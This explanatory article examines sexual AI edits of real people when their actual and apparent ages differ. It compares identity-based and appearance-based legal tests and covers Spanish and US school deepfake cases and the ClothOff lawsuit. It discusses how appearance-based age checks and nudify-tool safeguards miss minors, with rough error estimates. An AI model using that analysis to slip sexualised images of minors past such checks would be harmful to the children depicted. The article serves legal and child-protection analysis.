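# Image edits of real people where actual and apparent age conflict

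## The three ages in an edited photograph

Image-editing software can turn an ordinary photograph of a real person into a sexual image of that person, and generative AI has made this quick and cheap. The law is generally harsher when the person is a minor. *Definitions for chapter*, the section of the U.S. Code that defines terms for federal child pornography offences, sets the threshold at 18, as does the European Union's 2011 directive on child sexual abuse. The question "was this person under 18?" has one answer for an unedited photograph but can have several once the photograph is edited.

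Suppose someone uploads a photograph of a woman, now 27, to an AI tool and gets back a sexualised version. In the original, called the source photograph, she is 14 and fully dressed. (Ashley St. Clair, 27, alleges something close to this in a lawsuit against xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, according to Newsday.) Three ages matter here. Her actual age today, counted from her date of birth, is 27. Her age in the source photograph, meaning her actual age when it was taken, is 14. Her apparent age is how old she looks in the edited image, as judged by a viewer or estimated by software. If the edit leaves her face and build unchanged, she probably looks about 14. If it gives her an adult-looking body, she may pass for 20.

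Different edits of the same woman combine the ages differently:

| The edit | Actual age today | Age in the source photograph | Apparent age in the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexualises the photograph from age 14, leaving her looks alone | 27 | 14 | About 14 |
| Puts the face from that photograph on an adult-looking body | 27 | 14 | Adult |
| Sexualises a photograph from this year and makes her look like a child | 27 | 27 | Child |
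| Sexualises a photograph from this year, leaving her looks alone | 27 | 27 | About 27 |

De-aging means altering an image of a real person so that they look younger than they are. Making them look like a child is an extreme case.

The two actual ages are matters of record, but viewers' estimates of apparent age differ by years. *Disentangling Model and Human Data Uncertainty in Apparent Facial Age Estimation* (Foitos, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) used 7,591 face photographs with an average of 38 human guesses each. Its models, trained partly on the disagreement among the guessers, estimated the typical standard deviation of the guesses at 4.2 years. If guesses followed a bell curve of that width centred on the person's actual age, about four in ten viewers would judge a 17-year-old to be 18 or over, and about a quarter would take a 21-year-old for a minor. These figures are rough because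 they rely on an average from a dataset with few children in it. Viewers probably mistake minors for adults more often than this, because people tend to overestimate the age of young faces, as Foitos and colleagues note from earlier research.

An age classifier estimates from an image's pixels whether the person shown is a minor. Developers often train age-estimation models on apparent age, partly because human guesses are easy to collect, according to *Impact of Image Resolution on Age Estimation with DeepFace and InsightFace* (2025). A model trained this way predicts the age people would guess, which may differ from the person's actual age.

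### Sexual edits and the terms for them

These rules cover only sexual edits. They don't apply when a studio makes an actor look younger for a flashback or a family restores a torn portrait of a grandmother at age six, because nothing sexual appears in the result. The EU directive, for instance, requires the material to show sexually explicit conduct, real or simulated, or sexual organs for primarily sexual purposes.

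The legal meaning of "sexual" is less settled. Greijer and Doek (2025), in *Terminology Guidelines for the Protection of Children from Sexual Exploitation*, point out that partial nudity and erotic posing without explicit activity fall outside the definitions in the main international treaties and remain legal in many states. Norway and some other countries criminalise depictions that sexualise a child. So an edit that shows a 14-year-old in swimwear may be a crime in one country and lawful in another, even when her age is not in dispute.

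Many sexual edits come from a nudify tool, an app or site that turns a photograph of a clothed person into a fabricated nude image. Reporters for CBS News' *AI "nudify" apps that can digitally undress any photo pose back-to-school risk* ran AI-generated pictures of clothed adults through 70 photo-editing apps, and 19 returned nudity or explicit sexual content. Counts of nudify apps depend on how they are defined. The Tech Transparency Project, a research group, found 135 apps it considered capable of this, including some that could only produce pictures of people in bikinis or lingerie. IBTimes UK's *AI 'Nudify' Apps Downloaded by Accounts Posing as 13-Year-Olds Despite Safeguards* (2026) reports Apple's objection that some of the 135 were mainstream editors with no nude-image function.

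CSAM stands for child sexual abuse material, the term that police forces and child protection bodies now prefer to "child pornography". Greijer and Doek explain that "pornography" suggests consenting adults and legitimate material, whereas a child in such an image is a victim of abuse. The older term survives in US federal law and in the EU's 2011 directive. In June 2026, EU negotiators reached a provisional deal to update the directive, and The Brussels Times' *EU confronts abuse with AI-focused law updates, extended justice timelines* lists new offences for AI systems designed to make CSAM. Edited and computer-made pictures can also count as CSAM. British law calls them pseudo-photographs, meaning images made by computer graphics or any other means that appear to be photographs.

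A non-consensual intimate image is a nude or sexual image, real or fabricated, of an identifiable person that someone makes or shares without that person's consent. Usage varies slightly. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), a study of the technologies behind AI-made images of this kind, also includes threats to make or share them for money in the term.

### Why a real person is different from an invented one

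An invented character has no date of birth, so nobody can check a writer's claim that a drawn figure is 19, or 300. A rule about invented characters can only be based on how old the figure looks. International law mostly accepts this approach. The Lanzarote Convention, the Council of Europe's treaty on child sexual abuse, covers realistic images of children who do not exist, though states may opt out of criminalising the production and possession of such images. Greijer and Doek count three states that have opted out, among the 48 that have ratified the treaty.

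Apparent age is the only one of the three ages that the editor of a photograph can change, since a real person's date of birth is fixed. This is the main reason to treat real people differently from invented characters. A check based only on apparent age relies on what the edit may have altered and ignores two facts that it left untouched. A good rule ought to use those facts for the woman of 27, even though an invented character has only an apparent age to check.

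*It Takes a Forum* (2026), a study of the online trade in fabricated intimate images, also separates real people from fictional characters, but for a different purpose. It excludes fakes of fictional characters because it is about lack of consent, which doesn't apply to them.

### Two ways to test for age

An identity-anchored test depends on who the real person is and how old they are or were. United States federal law already applies such a test to producers of sexually explicit films, who must examine an identity document for every performer and record the performer's name and date of birth.

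An appearance-anchored test, such as the British rule on pseudo-photographs, goes by how old the person in the image looks. Under the *Protection of Children Act 1978*, courts must treat a pseudo-photograph as showing a child if that is the predominant impression it conveys, even if some of the physical characteristics are an adult's. Parliament added this rule in the 1990s, long before generative AI, but it suits composite pictures well, at least when the childlike features dominate.

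Each test catches edits that the other misses. If an editor puts the woman's face from the photograph at 14 on a convincingly adult body, the identity-anchored test catches the edit because the source photograph shows a girl of 14. The appearance-anchored test misses it because the result looks like an adult to a viewer or a classifier. If the editor instead starts from a photograph taken this year and makes her look about ten, the appearance-anchored test catches the edit because the result looks like a sexual image of a child. The identity-anchored test misses it because she was 27 in the source photograph and is 27 today.

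A test based on the person's identity must also specify the date at which her age is measured. If the checker asks only how old she is today, the answer is 27, and the test also misses the photograph from when she was 14. Congress closed that gap by defining an identifiable minor as a recognisable real person who was a minor when the image was made, or whose image as a minor was used to make it.

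The EU directive is less clear on this point. It lists "a child" and "any person appearing to be a child" separately, so it covers both actual and apparent age. It also allows member states to exempt cases where a person who appeared to be a child "was in fact 18 years of age or older at the ...". That works for a staged photograph of a young-looking adult, where only one date is relevant. When the edit is made 13 years after the source photograph, "the time of depiction" could plausibly mean either date.

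Using a person's actual age usually requires knowing who they are. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) found that 55.78% of the targets in sexual AI fakes it examined on the forum 4chan were not celebrities, rising to 60.26% in videos. One forum does not represent the whole internet, but even a system that could recognise every celebrity would have failed to find a name or birth date for more than half of these people. An appearance-anchored test needs only the picture, which is a large advantage for a company that handles millions of uploads from strangers.

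### Two wrongs that an edit can do

A sexual edit can sexualise a child, and it can depict a real person sexually without that person's consent. Age tests help identify only the first wrong, because the second is wrong at any age.

The U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) sets different rules for images of adults and minors. It makes publishing certain "digital forgeries" a federal crime, meaning fabricated intimate images that a reasonable person could not tell from authentic ones. When the person depicted is an adult, prosecutors must show that the publication lacked consent and that it caused harm or was meant to, along with some further conditions. When the person is a minor, consent is irrelevant, and prosecutors must instead show that the publisher intended to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the minor, or to arouse or gratify anyone's sexual desire. The maximum prison term is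 two years when the person depicted is an adult and three when the person is a minor. *EU nations agree to ban AI applications* (Gökmen, 2026) reports that European negotiators made a similar distinction in May 2026, when they agreed to ban AI practices that generate "non-consensual sexual and intimate content or child sexual abuse material".

Many edits both violate a real person's consent and sexualise a child. A 15-year-old whose classmate puts her photograph through a nudify tool suffers both wrongs, and *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* therefore also classes AI-made intimate images of children as CSAM. An adult in the same position, with her apparent age unchanged, suffers only the violation of consent. If the child is invented, there is no real person to consent, so the only possible complaint is that the image sexualises a child.

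The hard case is a sexual image of an adult whom an editor has made look like a child. The edit plainly wrongs her because nobody asked her, but it is debatable whether it also sexualises a child, since no child was involved. The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child still encourages states to outlaw sexual images of "persons appearing to be children", because it believes that such material seriously affects children's right to dignity. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), however, the US Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on images that appeared to show minors, because the ban covered material that involved no real child and was not obscene.

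The woman with the photograph from age 14 suffers both wrongs, and her consent would remove only one of them. At 27, she can consent to a sexual image of herself as she is now. But even if she agreed to a sexually explicit edit of the old photograph, the result could still meet the federal definition of child pornography, which has no exception for cases where the person depicted consents as an adult.

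## Spain: the Almendralejo schoolgirls

In the late summer of 2023, boys in Almendralejo, a town of 30,000 people in south-western Spain, used AI apps to turn ordinary photographs of local girls into fake nudes. One of the apps, ClothOff, later faced a lawsuit in the United States. The case is simpler in one respect than that of the 27-year-old woman with a photograph from age 14, because the Almendralejo girls were minors both in the source photographs and when the boys edited them, so nobody had to decide which date counts. But the naked bodies in the images were not the girls' own, which complicates the case.

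### From the photographs to the judgment

The boys took the photographs from the girls' social media profiles and shared the edited versions in two WhatsApp groups, according to a court statement quoted in The Independent's *Spain court sentences 15 schoolchildren for spreading AI-generated naked images of classmates*. *'Deepfakes' sexuales* (2026), a later account by Spain's public broadcaster RTVE, also mentions Telegram. The start date is uncertain. *¿Es posible sancionar penalmente en España la difusión de las deepfakes pornográficas?* (Sánchez Benítez, 2025), a legal commentary on the judgment, reports that the court placed the events at some point in August or September. But a mother quoted in Nsemgh's *Spain sentences 15 schoolchildren over AI generated naked images* (2024) said the images had been going round since July.

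Sources also differ on the number and ages of the victims. Sánchez Benítez, working from the judgment, gives twenty girls aged 11 to 15. The Olive Press' *15 schoolboys get probation for spreading AI-created naked images of girls* (2024) also gives twenty, but "aged mainly between 12 and 15". The Independent says that at least 20 girls may have been victims, and RTVE says about twenty. The figures from the judgment are the best available, though they include only the victims known to the court. RTVE gives the boys' ages as 13 to 15.

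A group of mothers went to the police in September 2023. The images were convincing enough that one girl swore to her parents she had done nothing, according to press reports that Sánchez Benítez cites. A mother told Reuters that other girls had kept quiet because they feared being blamed, and several needed psychological treatment.

The case never went to a contested trial. In May 2024 the families accepted a proposal from the prosecutors, which spared the girls court proceedings, as Digital Extremadura's *Quince menores condenados en Almendralejo por difundir imágenes falsas de chicas desnudas* reports. The juvenile court in Badajoz, the provincial capital, issued its judgment on 20 June and announced it on 9 July. It held 15 minors responsible for 20 counts of creating child abuse images, in the wording of the English-language press, and 20 counts of offences against the girls' moral integrity.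 (Sánchez Benítez describes the first group as distributing child pornography, the term that the Spanish Penal Code still uses.)

Each boy received a year's probation, with compulsory classes on sex and relationships, responsible use of technology, and gender equality. The court also ordered that their phones be returned after a factory reset to delete the images. It made the boys pay costs but awarded the girls no compensation, an omission that surprised Sánchez Benítez. One mother told The Olive Press that the families had wanted the boys educated and not jailed.

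Prosecutors could not charge any boy of 13, because Spanish law treats children under 14 as incapable of criminal responsibility, however serious the act. The juvenile justice law covers offenders from 14 to 17 and provides for "measures" in place of ordinary sentences. Díaz-Maroto, a criminal law professor, lists probation among the non-custodial measures with an educational purpose.

### A child's face on another body

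The court found that the boys had put the girls' real faces on naked female bodies. Accounts differ on where the bodies came from. Digital Extremadura, relaying the regional high court, says they belonged to "other women", while the law firm ECIJA's *Misuse of deepfakes in Spain* (2025) calls them digitally generated. An AI ethics lecturer interviewed in Andalucía Información's *Los deepfakes sexuales no son nuevos, pero sí la popularización* said tools of this kind keep the face and simulate the rest. The published accounts don't mention how old the bodies looked, but "other women" suggests adults.

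If so, a test of how old the body looks could pass every one of these images. A moderator or an age classifier that relied on build and physical development would wrongly classify the girl as an adult woman, because the body shown may well have been an adult's.

Checking the face as well would help, but less for the older girls. Foitos and colleagues' rough estimate of how widely viewers' guesses vary implies that about one viewer in twenty would judge an 11-year-old's face to be 18 or over, and about one in four would judge a 15-year-old's that way. An adult-looking body would probably push the guesses higher.

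The girls' actual ages, by contrast, were never in doubt. Their parents had reported the images and the police knew who the girls were, so the court did not need to estimate their ages from the images. According to Sánchez Benítez, the court made its child pornography finding because all the victims were minors.

Article 189 of the Penal Code covers realistic images of a minor in sexually explicit conduct, or of a minor's sexual organs for primarily sexual purposes. A defence lawyer could object that the naked body in a composite belongs to an adult, or to nobody, and so isn't a minor's. This can be answered from the court's findings of fact, which describe the images as realistically appearing to show the girls themselves. On that reading, appearance determines only who the picture seems to portray. If it seems to portray a particular girl, her date of birth determines her age, and the apparent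 age of the body is irrelevant. This is an identity-anchored test, with the added condition that the fake must look real.

That seems the right reading, because the harm to the girls came from other people mistaking the bodies for the girls' own. But the judgment is weaker legal authority than its publicity suggests. The boys accepted the outcome, so no lawyer argued the objection at a trial and no judge had to reject it. Spain's youth ministry still cited the judgment as a precedent in January 2026, when it asked prosecutors to investigate the chatbot Grok, as Infobae's *Juventud e Infancia pide a Fiscalía que investigue a la IA* (2026) reports.

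Police have taken the same approach since. In May 2026 the Guardia Civil, one of Spain's national police forces, announced that it was investigating a man in the province of Cáceres, north of Badajoz, for creating images. According to Telecinco's *La Guardia Civil investiga a un hombre en Cáceres por crear imágenes* (2026), they put the faces of "perfectly recognisable" minors on naked bodies. The force said this can be a serious sexual offence even when the images are artificial.

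The court could easily apply an identity-anchored test in Almendralejo because the people involved knew one another. The company behind a nudify tool handles strangers' photographs, so it could not have applied that test. It could still refuse all requests to undress people, or refuse those where the person's face looks young.

The second set of counts did not depend on age. Article 173.1 of the Penal Code punishes degrading treatment, and the court applied it because the images had caused the girls "humiliation and distress". The article could also apply if the victim were a woman of 30. However, an adult offender faces at most two years in prison for degrading treatment, whereas RTVE reports that sentences can reach nine years in some cases where the victim is under 18.

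### The data protection fine

The Spanish Data Protection Agency opened its own inquiry in September 2023, after seeing the news reports. One of the families filed a complaint a few days later, according to Ara's *Groundbreaking sanction* (2025). The agency fined one of the boys €2,000 for distributing the images, then cut the sum to €1,200 because he admitted responsibility and his family paid voluntarily. It decided the case around September 2025, but the details only became public on 6 November. Spanish media called the fine the first in Europe for this kind of content, according to The Star's *Spain issues fine for AI-generated sexual images of minors* (2025).

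The agency based its decision on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which has no rule specifically about sexual images. It reasoned that a picture of a person is personal data if someone can identify that person from it, even if the picture has been digitally altered. Distributing the picture counts as processing the data. Article 6(1) allows processing only on the grounds it lists, such as consent or a legal obligation, and the boy had none of them.

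That argument does not depend on how old anyone looks. The regulation protects people of every age, so the agency needed to establish only that the faces belonged to real, recognisable people. An adult-looking body, however convincing, could not have helped the boy, because the image would still have contained the face and therefore personal data.

The victims' actual age affected how serious the breach was. The decision refers to the enhanced protection due to them and cites a Spanish provision on minors online, from which ECIJA infers that they were under 18.

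Data protection law can also apply to offenders too young for the juvenile court. A month after the fine, in a separate case, the agency issued a formal warning to a 13-year-old boy who had distributed a fake image of a girl's face on someone else's naked body, Sánchez Benítez reports. The parents of an offender under 14 may have to pay any fine, which can be as high as €10,000 according to a 2023 report in Andalucía Información.

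The GDPR is a weak tool here because it treats a sexual fake of a child as an unlawfully used photograph. The agency found that the boy had no right to distribute images of the girls' faces, and left the question of sexual abuse material to the criminal courts. ECIJA calls the €1,200 fine derisory beside the damage such images can do, which is hard to dispute if the fine is considered alone. But the boy had already received a year's probation for the same acts, and Sánchez Benítez raises the concern that the fine may have punished him twice for one offence.

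### Spanish law since 2023

Spain still has no specific offence for sexual deepfakes, meaning realistic fakes made with AI. RTVE's *25N Violencia Digital* (2026) says Spain reformed its Penal Code in 2025 to punish them, but this appears to be a mistake. The government's bill on minors in digital environments, which contained the new offence, entered Congress in March 2025 and was still in committee when Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez called an early election in October 2026. The bill lapsed when parliament was dissolved, according to laSexta's *Las leyes del Gobierno que decaen por el adelanto electoral*.

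Despite its title, the bill would have protected adults too. A new Article 173 bis would have set one to two years in prison for distributing AI-made images or audio that realistically simulate a person in a sexual or seriously degrading situation. The minimum would have risen to 18 months if the offender made the fake accessible to many people online. The prosecution would also have had to prove that the accused intended to undermine the victim's moral integrity, which could be difficult against a teenager who says he shared the picture as a joke.

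The draft offence applied to victims of all ages, but it did not cover making or keeping a fake without sharing it. Sánchez Benítez points out that such conduct would have been a crime only if it amounted to child pornography, and therefore only if the victim was a minor. Whether an unshared fake was a crime would therefore still have depended on the victim's actual age.

Lawyers and families disagree about whether Spain needs the new offence. One of the Almendralejo mothers told RTVE that when the families first complained, they found a legal vacuum and felt unable to defend themselves. Sánchez Benítez thinks the existing law is enough. The court convicted under it, and degrading treatment already carries the same two-year maximum as the proposed offence. He thinks the new offence would be mainly symbolic. He seems to be right about child victims, at least while courts read Article 189 as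 the Badajoz court did. His argument is less secure for adults, because the Almendralejo judgment involved no adult victims.

The election also stopped a reform of the civil law, and Orain's *Lo que queda en el aire* (2026) lists both bills among those the dissolution halted. The government first approved a draft of the reform in January 2026, according to Teleamazonas' *De la ley del 82 a la era Grok* (2026), a reprint of an El País article. The reform would have updated a 1982 statute on honour, privacy and a person's own image to make it unlawful to use someone's AI-generated likeness or voice without permission. The version approved in July set the age for consenting to the use of one's image at 16, as Qué!'s *La ley del derecho al honor de 2026* (2026) reports. A 17-year-old could thus have agreed to an ordinary use of her picture while still being a minor under child pornography law.

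The criminal bill may return. In early November, youth minister Sira Rego said she expected the parliament elected on 29 November to pass it within a few months, almost as a formality, according to Infobae's *Sira Rego* (2026). Europa Press' *El PSOE se compromete a aprobar la ley de protección de menores* reports that her coalition partners in the Socialist party promised to pass it within the first year of the new legislature. Both are campaign statements. In January, El País noted that each of the two reforms needed an absolute majority in Congress, which the government struggled to assemble. A 2024 EU directive on sexual deepfakes gives member states, including Spain, until 2027 to bring their laws into line.

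In January 2024, the European Commission told a Spanish member of the European Parliament that the app used in Almendralejo did not appear to fall under the EU's online safety rules because its platform was too small, according to O'Brien and Hadero's *Boys are taking images of female classmates and using AI to deepfake* (2024). Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned AI systems that make CSAM or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their express consent, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, according to Telecinco's *El testimonio la madre de una de las niñas que fue víctima* (2026).

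## United States: the Westfield and Lancaster school cases

In 2023, boys at two American schools made fake nudes of girls they knew, much as the boys in Almendralejo had done. Police in Westfield, New Jersey, brought no charges, while two boys in Lancaster, Pennsylvania, admitted 59 felony counts of sexual abuse of children. The evidence helps explain the difference, because Lancaster police obtained hundreds of the images and Westfield police never got access to the pupils' phones. The victims' ages don't explain it. The known Westfield victims were all minors, according to a complaint one of them filed, and so were 59 of the 60 victims police identified in Lancaster.

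### Westfield: an inquiry without charges

The images date from the summer of 2023, but Westfield High School learned of them only on 20 October, according to a school statement in WHYY's *Teen girls are being victimized by deepfake nudes*. One victim alleges that a boy befriended her on Instagram, saved ordinary photographs of her and other girls, altered them with an AI tool and shared the results on Snapchat. Yané (2023) reported in *Officials* that seven victims had been positively identified. One of the seven, Francesca Mani, thought there might be more than 30. She has since campaigned under her own name.

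The school contacted parents on the day it found out. According to The New York Times' *Teen Girls Confront an Epidemic of Deepfake Nudes in Schools* (2024), the district said it had immediately opened an investigation and consulted the police, and had given the year group counselling. The school also told parents it believed all the images had been deleted. Five months later, Francesca's mother, Dorota Mani, accused the school and the district of "making this incident vanish into thin air".

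In January 2024, police told one victim's family that they could not bring charges. TAPinto's *Lawsuit Criticizes Lack of Charges in Westfield Fake Nude Pix Case* (2024) gives two reasons: the accused boy and potential witnesses would not talk to the police or hand over their devices, and the police could not use what the school had gathered. Westfield's mayor and police chief had already explained that the school's interviews were inadmissible in court because administrators questioned pupils without a parent or lawyer present.

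Police elsewhere did not always depend on cooperation. In Issaquah, Washington, where a teenage boy allegedly made similar images that October, officers obtained several search warrants, WHYY reports. The Westfield chief would presumably answer that he needed statements from victims and witnesses to establish probable cause for a warrant.

The legality of the images was also disputed. The accused boy's lawyer argued that no state or federal law prohibited them, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ teen victim of AI nudes sues student accused of spreading them*. Mary Anne Franks, a law professor who leads the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, thought that New Jersey's existing law on the sexual exploitation of minors might apply, though it would not have protected adults in the same position. On her reading, whether there was a crime depended on the girls' actual ages. New Jersey has since made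 it an offence to create or distribute such images of anyone without consent.

### The suit against the classmate

A 15-year-old victim, under the name Jane Doe, and her parents sued the boy in federal court on 2 February 2024. Connell Foley's *Karen Randall Quoted in NJLJ Story Concerning "Deepfake" Porn* (2024) notes that the suit combined ordinary injury claims with claims under two federal statutes. The complaint described the girls as "identifiable minors", a term from federal law that is important when an image is partly fabricated.

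*Student Files Federal Suit After AI Image Manipulation* (Moen, 2024) reports that the family asked for $150,000 for each time someone had shared the images, while New Jersey 101.5 reported $150,000 per image. Either way, nobody could calculate the total without knowing how many images existed or where they had gone. A judge soon issued a temporary order that barred the boy from viewing or sharing nude images and from deleting data on his phone and computer. This allowed the civil court to protect evidence that the police had been unable to examine.

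That evidence was harder to get. Doe's lawyer, Shane Vogt, told Indicator, a publication that covers digital deception, that she had at first only wanted to find out what had happened and which images the boy had used. Her age strengthened her claim by letting her sue under child pornography statutes, but those statutes also led witnesses to invoke their Fifth Amendment right against self-incrimination.

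By December 2024, the plaintiff in what appears to be the same case wanted to add the boy's parents and a second family as defendants. Law360's *AI Deepfake Teen Victim Seeks ‘Novel’ Parental Duty, Defendant Says* (2024) reports that a boy accused of conspiring to make the images objected that this would impose a "novel" duty on parents for everything their children do with technology.

### Lancaster: 60 victims and 59 counts

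The two Lancaster boys were 14 when they made the images. In 2023 and 2024, they merged pictures of girls from yearbooks, social media and video calls with nude or sexual images of adults, according to CBS News' *Pennsylvania teenagers get probation after using AI to create fake nudes*. Most of the girls attended Lancaster Country Day School, a private school with about 600 pupils.

In November 2023, one of the boys sent an altered image to a chat room of other pupils, apparently by mistake. The school then received an anonymous tip, through Pennsylvania's school safety line, naming a pupil rumoured to have such images. The Lancaster County District Attorney's Office later established that the school told neither the police nor ChildLine, the state's child abuse hotline. Families now suing the school say that in its inquiry it questioned the accused pupil, who denied everything, and that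 the boys carried on until May 2024. Parents went to the police that month.

At first, one mother had heard of about ten other girls, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Two Lancaster students were charged with 59 counts of sexual abuse* (2024). Police eventually identified 60 victims, of whom 48 were pupils at the school and 12 were acquaintances who appeared in pupils' photographs. Records from Discord, the messaging platform the boys used, contained 347 images and videos.

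In December 2024, prosecutors charged each boy with 59 counts of sexual abuse of children, 59 of possessing child pornography and 59 of disseminating photographs, along with other offences. Fifty-nine of the 60 victims were minors. The other was over 18 and apparently added nothing to these counts, although the boys had treated her photograph in the same way. Prosecutors seem to have counted victims by date of birth, regardless of how old they looked in the edited images.

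The District Attorney's Office did not specify whether the sixtieth victim was over 18 when the source photograph was taken or only when the boys edited it. If she was an adult in the photograph, leaving her out of the child abuse counts was straightforward. If she was 17 in the photograph and turned 18 before the edit, prosecutors could have argued for including her because the photograph showed a minor.

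Both boys, by then 16, admitted the 59 counts of sexual abuse of children on 12 March 2026, along with conspiracy and a misdemeanour obscenity charge, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *2 Teenagers Admit in Juvenile Court to Numerous Felonies* (2026). Two weeks later, the judge gave each of them six months' probation and 60 hours of community service. He also banned them from contacting the victims and ordered $12,000 in restitution to cover counselling, according to the office's *2 Teens in Lancaster Co. Juvenile Court Ordered to Serve Probation*. The boys in the Almendralejo case received probation twice as long.

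The judge said that if the boys had been adults, they would probably have gone to state prison. If they stay out of legal trouble, they can have the case expunged after two years. Neither boy apologised in court, though lawyers for one of them said afterwards that he was "extremely remorseful".

The same lawyers argued that the images "contained nudity but did not contain any representations of sexual conduct". They may have had in mind the kind of gap that leaves partial nudity outside some legal definitions of sexual material. No court has decided that argument, and a lawyer for the other boy said that the "underlying legal issues" would have to wait for a different case. As in Almendralejo, no judge had to rule on whether a girl's face on an adult's naked body is child pornography.

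The prosecutors clearly thought the edited images still showed children. The Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General defines a morphed image as a child's picture merged with a nude or sexual one, whether the second picture is computer-made or shows an adult. Under that definition, using an adult's body does not make the result a picture of an adult.

### Why only one case led to charges

Neither state had a law written for AI images when the boys made them. Pennsylvania's amendments took effect on 20 December 2024, about two weeks after prosecutors announced the Lancaster charges, so they had to rely on older offences. New Jersey's old law may have been weaker, but no criminal case tested the argument that it did not cover such images. Westfield police attributed their decision to a lack of usable evidence, not to an inadequate law.

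The Lancaster police could find the images without the boys' cooperation because Discord's records contained the altered pictures and the conversations about them. Officers also examined one boy's phone. This evidence gave prosecutors the content of the images and a link to the people who made them. The Westfield police had neither the school's interviews nor the devices.

A third case suggests that a better law doesn't solve this problem. In December 2025, girls at Radnor High School, also in Pennsylvania, heard that a classmate had made pornographic videos of them. The state's new law was already in force, and the girls' ages were easy to establish. But the alleged images never turned up, and police charged the boy with harassment, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Radnor and Council Rock students made AI deepfakes of classmates* (2026). The district said that he had made images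 of classmates that "move and dance". The videos may not have been explicit enough for a more serious charge, but nobody can tell without seeing them.

Telling the police quickly does not guarantee charges. Westfield's school did so and no charges followed, while the Lancaster boys ended up in court even though their school delayed. If the families are right that the boys continued making images until May, the delay gave them about six more months to do so.

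District Attorney Heather Adams concluded that the Lancaster school had committed no crime by not reporting. Pennsylvania's definition of child abuse exempted harm by one child to another, and AI child pornography was not on the list of offences that staff had to report even when the offender was a child. She urged legislators to add it. They have since advanced a bill that would require schools to alert the police immediately.

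In June 2026 the families sued the school, members of its staff, the two boys and the unknown companies whose AI tools produced the images, according to Legal Newsline's *Pa. school sued over deepfake nude images of students*. WHP 580's *School Seeks Dismissal of AI Deepfake Lawsuit* (2026) reports that the school asked the court in July to dismiss the case, arguing that it had met its legal duties. Adams' finding only partly helps the school, because she was deciding whether anyone had committed a crime, and a school can be negligent without breaking the criminal law.

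### The suit against ClothOff

In October 2025, a 17-year-old from New Jersey sued the company behind ClothOff, the nudify tool that she says a classmate used on her photograph. Vogt represents her too, along with a Yale Law School clinic. From what he told Indicator, she appears to be the same client who had already sued the classmate. Francesca Mani's family is not involved.

The company is AI/Robotics Venture Strategy 3 Ltd., registered in the British Virgin Islands. The other defendants are two siblings from Minsk, Belarus, who, according to the plaintiff, developed the service and run it. She and her parents argue that the defendants offered a tool that could undress nearly anyone without the safeguards needed to prevent CSAM or non-consensual intimate images, according to Mealey's *Minor Sues Over ClothOff AI That Turns Images Into ‘Hyperrealistic’ Porn* (2025). Vogt believes existing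 law is sufficient, including product liability (the law on defective products).

Fox News' *Teen girl sues AI company ClothOff over fake nude images* reports that she wants the defendants to delete the images, stop using them to train AI and pay damages. She also wants the tool taken off the internet. Removing it would have a wider effect than winning a case against one classmate, because ClothOff had over three million users in November 2024, according to New Jersey 101.5. Indicator reports that other nudify tools allegedly run on ClothOff's technology.

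The family was still pursuing the case when New Jersey 101.5 covered it in 2026. The main obstacle is that the defendants are in Belarus and the British Virgin Islands. A plaintiff must formally deliver the lawsuit to them, which is difficult, and collecting any damages would probably be even harder.

The plaintiff was 14 when she posted the photograph of herself at the beach. TAPinto gives her age at the time of the incident as 15. The difference has no legal importance, since she was a minor on either date. She turns 18 by October 2026 at the latest. After that, a new edit of the same photograph would pass any check based only on her current age, as with the 27-year-old woman in the first section.

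### What a tool can learn from one photograph

Schools keep pupils' dates of birth, so the Westfield and Lancaster schools could have looked up the age of any pupil they recognised. The Lancaster police also had to identify 12 victims who were not at the school, and they needed people to match faces to names. An identity-anchored test gives a reliable answer, but in this case it required the victims' help. Girls described in court the shock of having to pick out their own faces in pornographic pictures.

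ClothOff had only the picture, from which software could have estimated the girl's apparent age, with a real chance of error. Foitos and colleagues' rough figure for the spread of human guesses implies that about one viewer in six would take a typical 14-year-old for 18 or over. The ages of the Lancaster girls are not public, but if all 59 had looked like typical 14-year-olds, software whose estimates had the same spread would have judged about ten of them to be 18 or over.

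A company can reduce such misses by setting the age threshold above 18. On the same rough assumptions, a tool that refused to edit photos of anyone who looked under 25 would miss fewer than one 14-year-old in a hundred. It would also refuse about half of all 25-year-olds, which is a serious problem for an ordinary photo editor but hardly one for a service that makes nude images of people without their consent.

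The surroundings can also indicate a person's age. A yearbook page or a classroom strongly suggests a pupil, while a beach gives little indication. Cropping the picture to the face removes this evidence.

A tool cannot determine from a photograph a stranger's date of birth or whether she agreed to the edit. It also cannot reliably determine when the photograph was taken. If the uploaded file is a screenshot, as some of the Westfield files may have been, any date attached to it is probably the date of the screenshot.

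ClothOff told Fox News that making CSAM with its service was "technically impossible" and that it blocked attempts involving minors or "non-consenting individuals". Neither claim is credible for a tool that works from a photograph alone, because some 17-year-olds look 20 and a photograph doesn't show whether the person consented. The plaintiff's case, if she proves it, would be a counterexample, as would the Spanish one.

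### How many pupils are affected

The school cases can't show how common these images are, because they came to light through accidents, rumours and tips. The researcher Genevieve Oh found more than 143,000 new deepfake videos online in 2023, more than in all previous years combined, but her figure covers victims of every age and excludes still images like those in Westfield.

The obvious alternative is to survey young people, but the results depend heavily on the question. Lancaster Country Day School had 48 known victims among roughly 600 pupils. If a survey had asked everyone there whether somebody had made a fake nude of them, 8% would have said yes, assuming every victim knew and answered truthfully. If it had asked whether they knew anyone this had happened to, nearly every older pupil could truthfully have said yes because of the same 48 girls.

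Many victims also do not know that the images exist. The Lancaster boys exchanged theirs in a private chat, and the police found victims the first parents to complain had not known about. A survey in early 2024 would have missed any girl who had not yet found out, and others might have kept quiet for fear of being blamed, as some of the girls in Almendralejo did.

Self-reports can also overcount cases. The Radnor girls had good reason to believe that a classmate had made pornographic videos of them, and could honestly have said so in a survey, but nobody has found the videos. Respondents can usually report their own age reliably, but they are much less likely to know which photograph someone used, how old they were in it or how old they look in the result, especially if they have never seen the image.

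## The US legal definition of an identifiable minor

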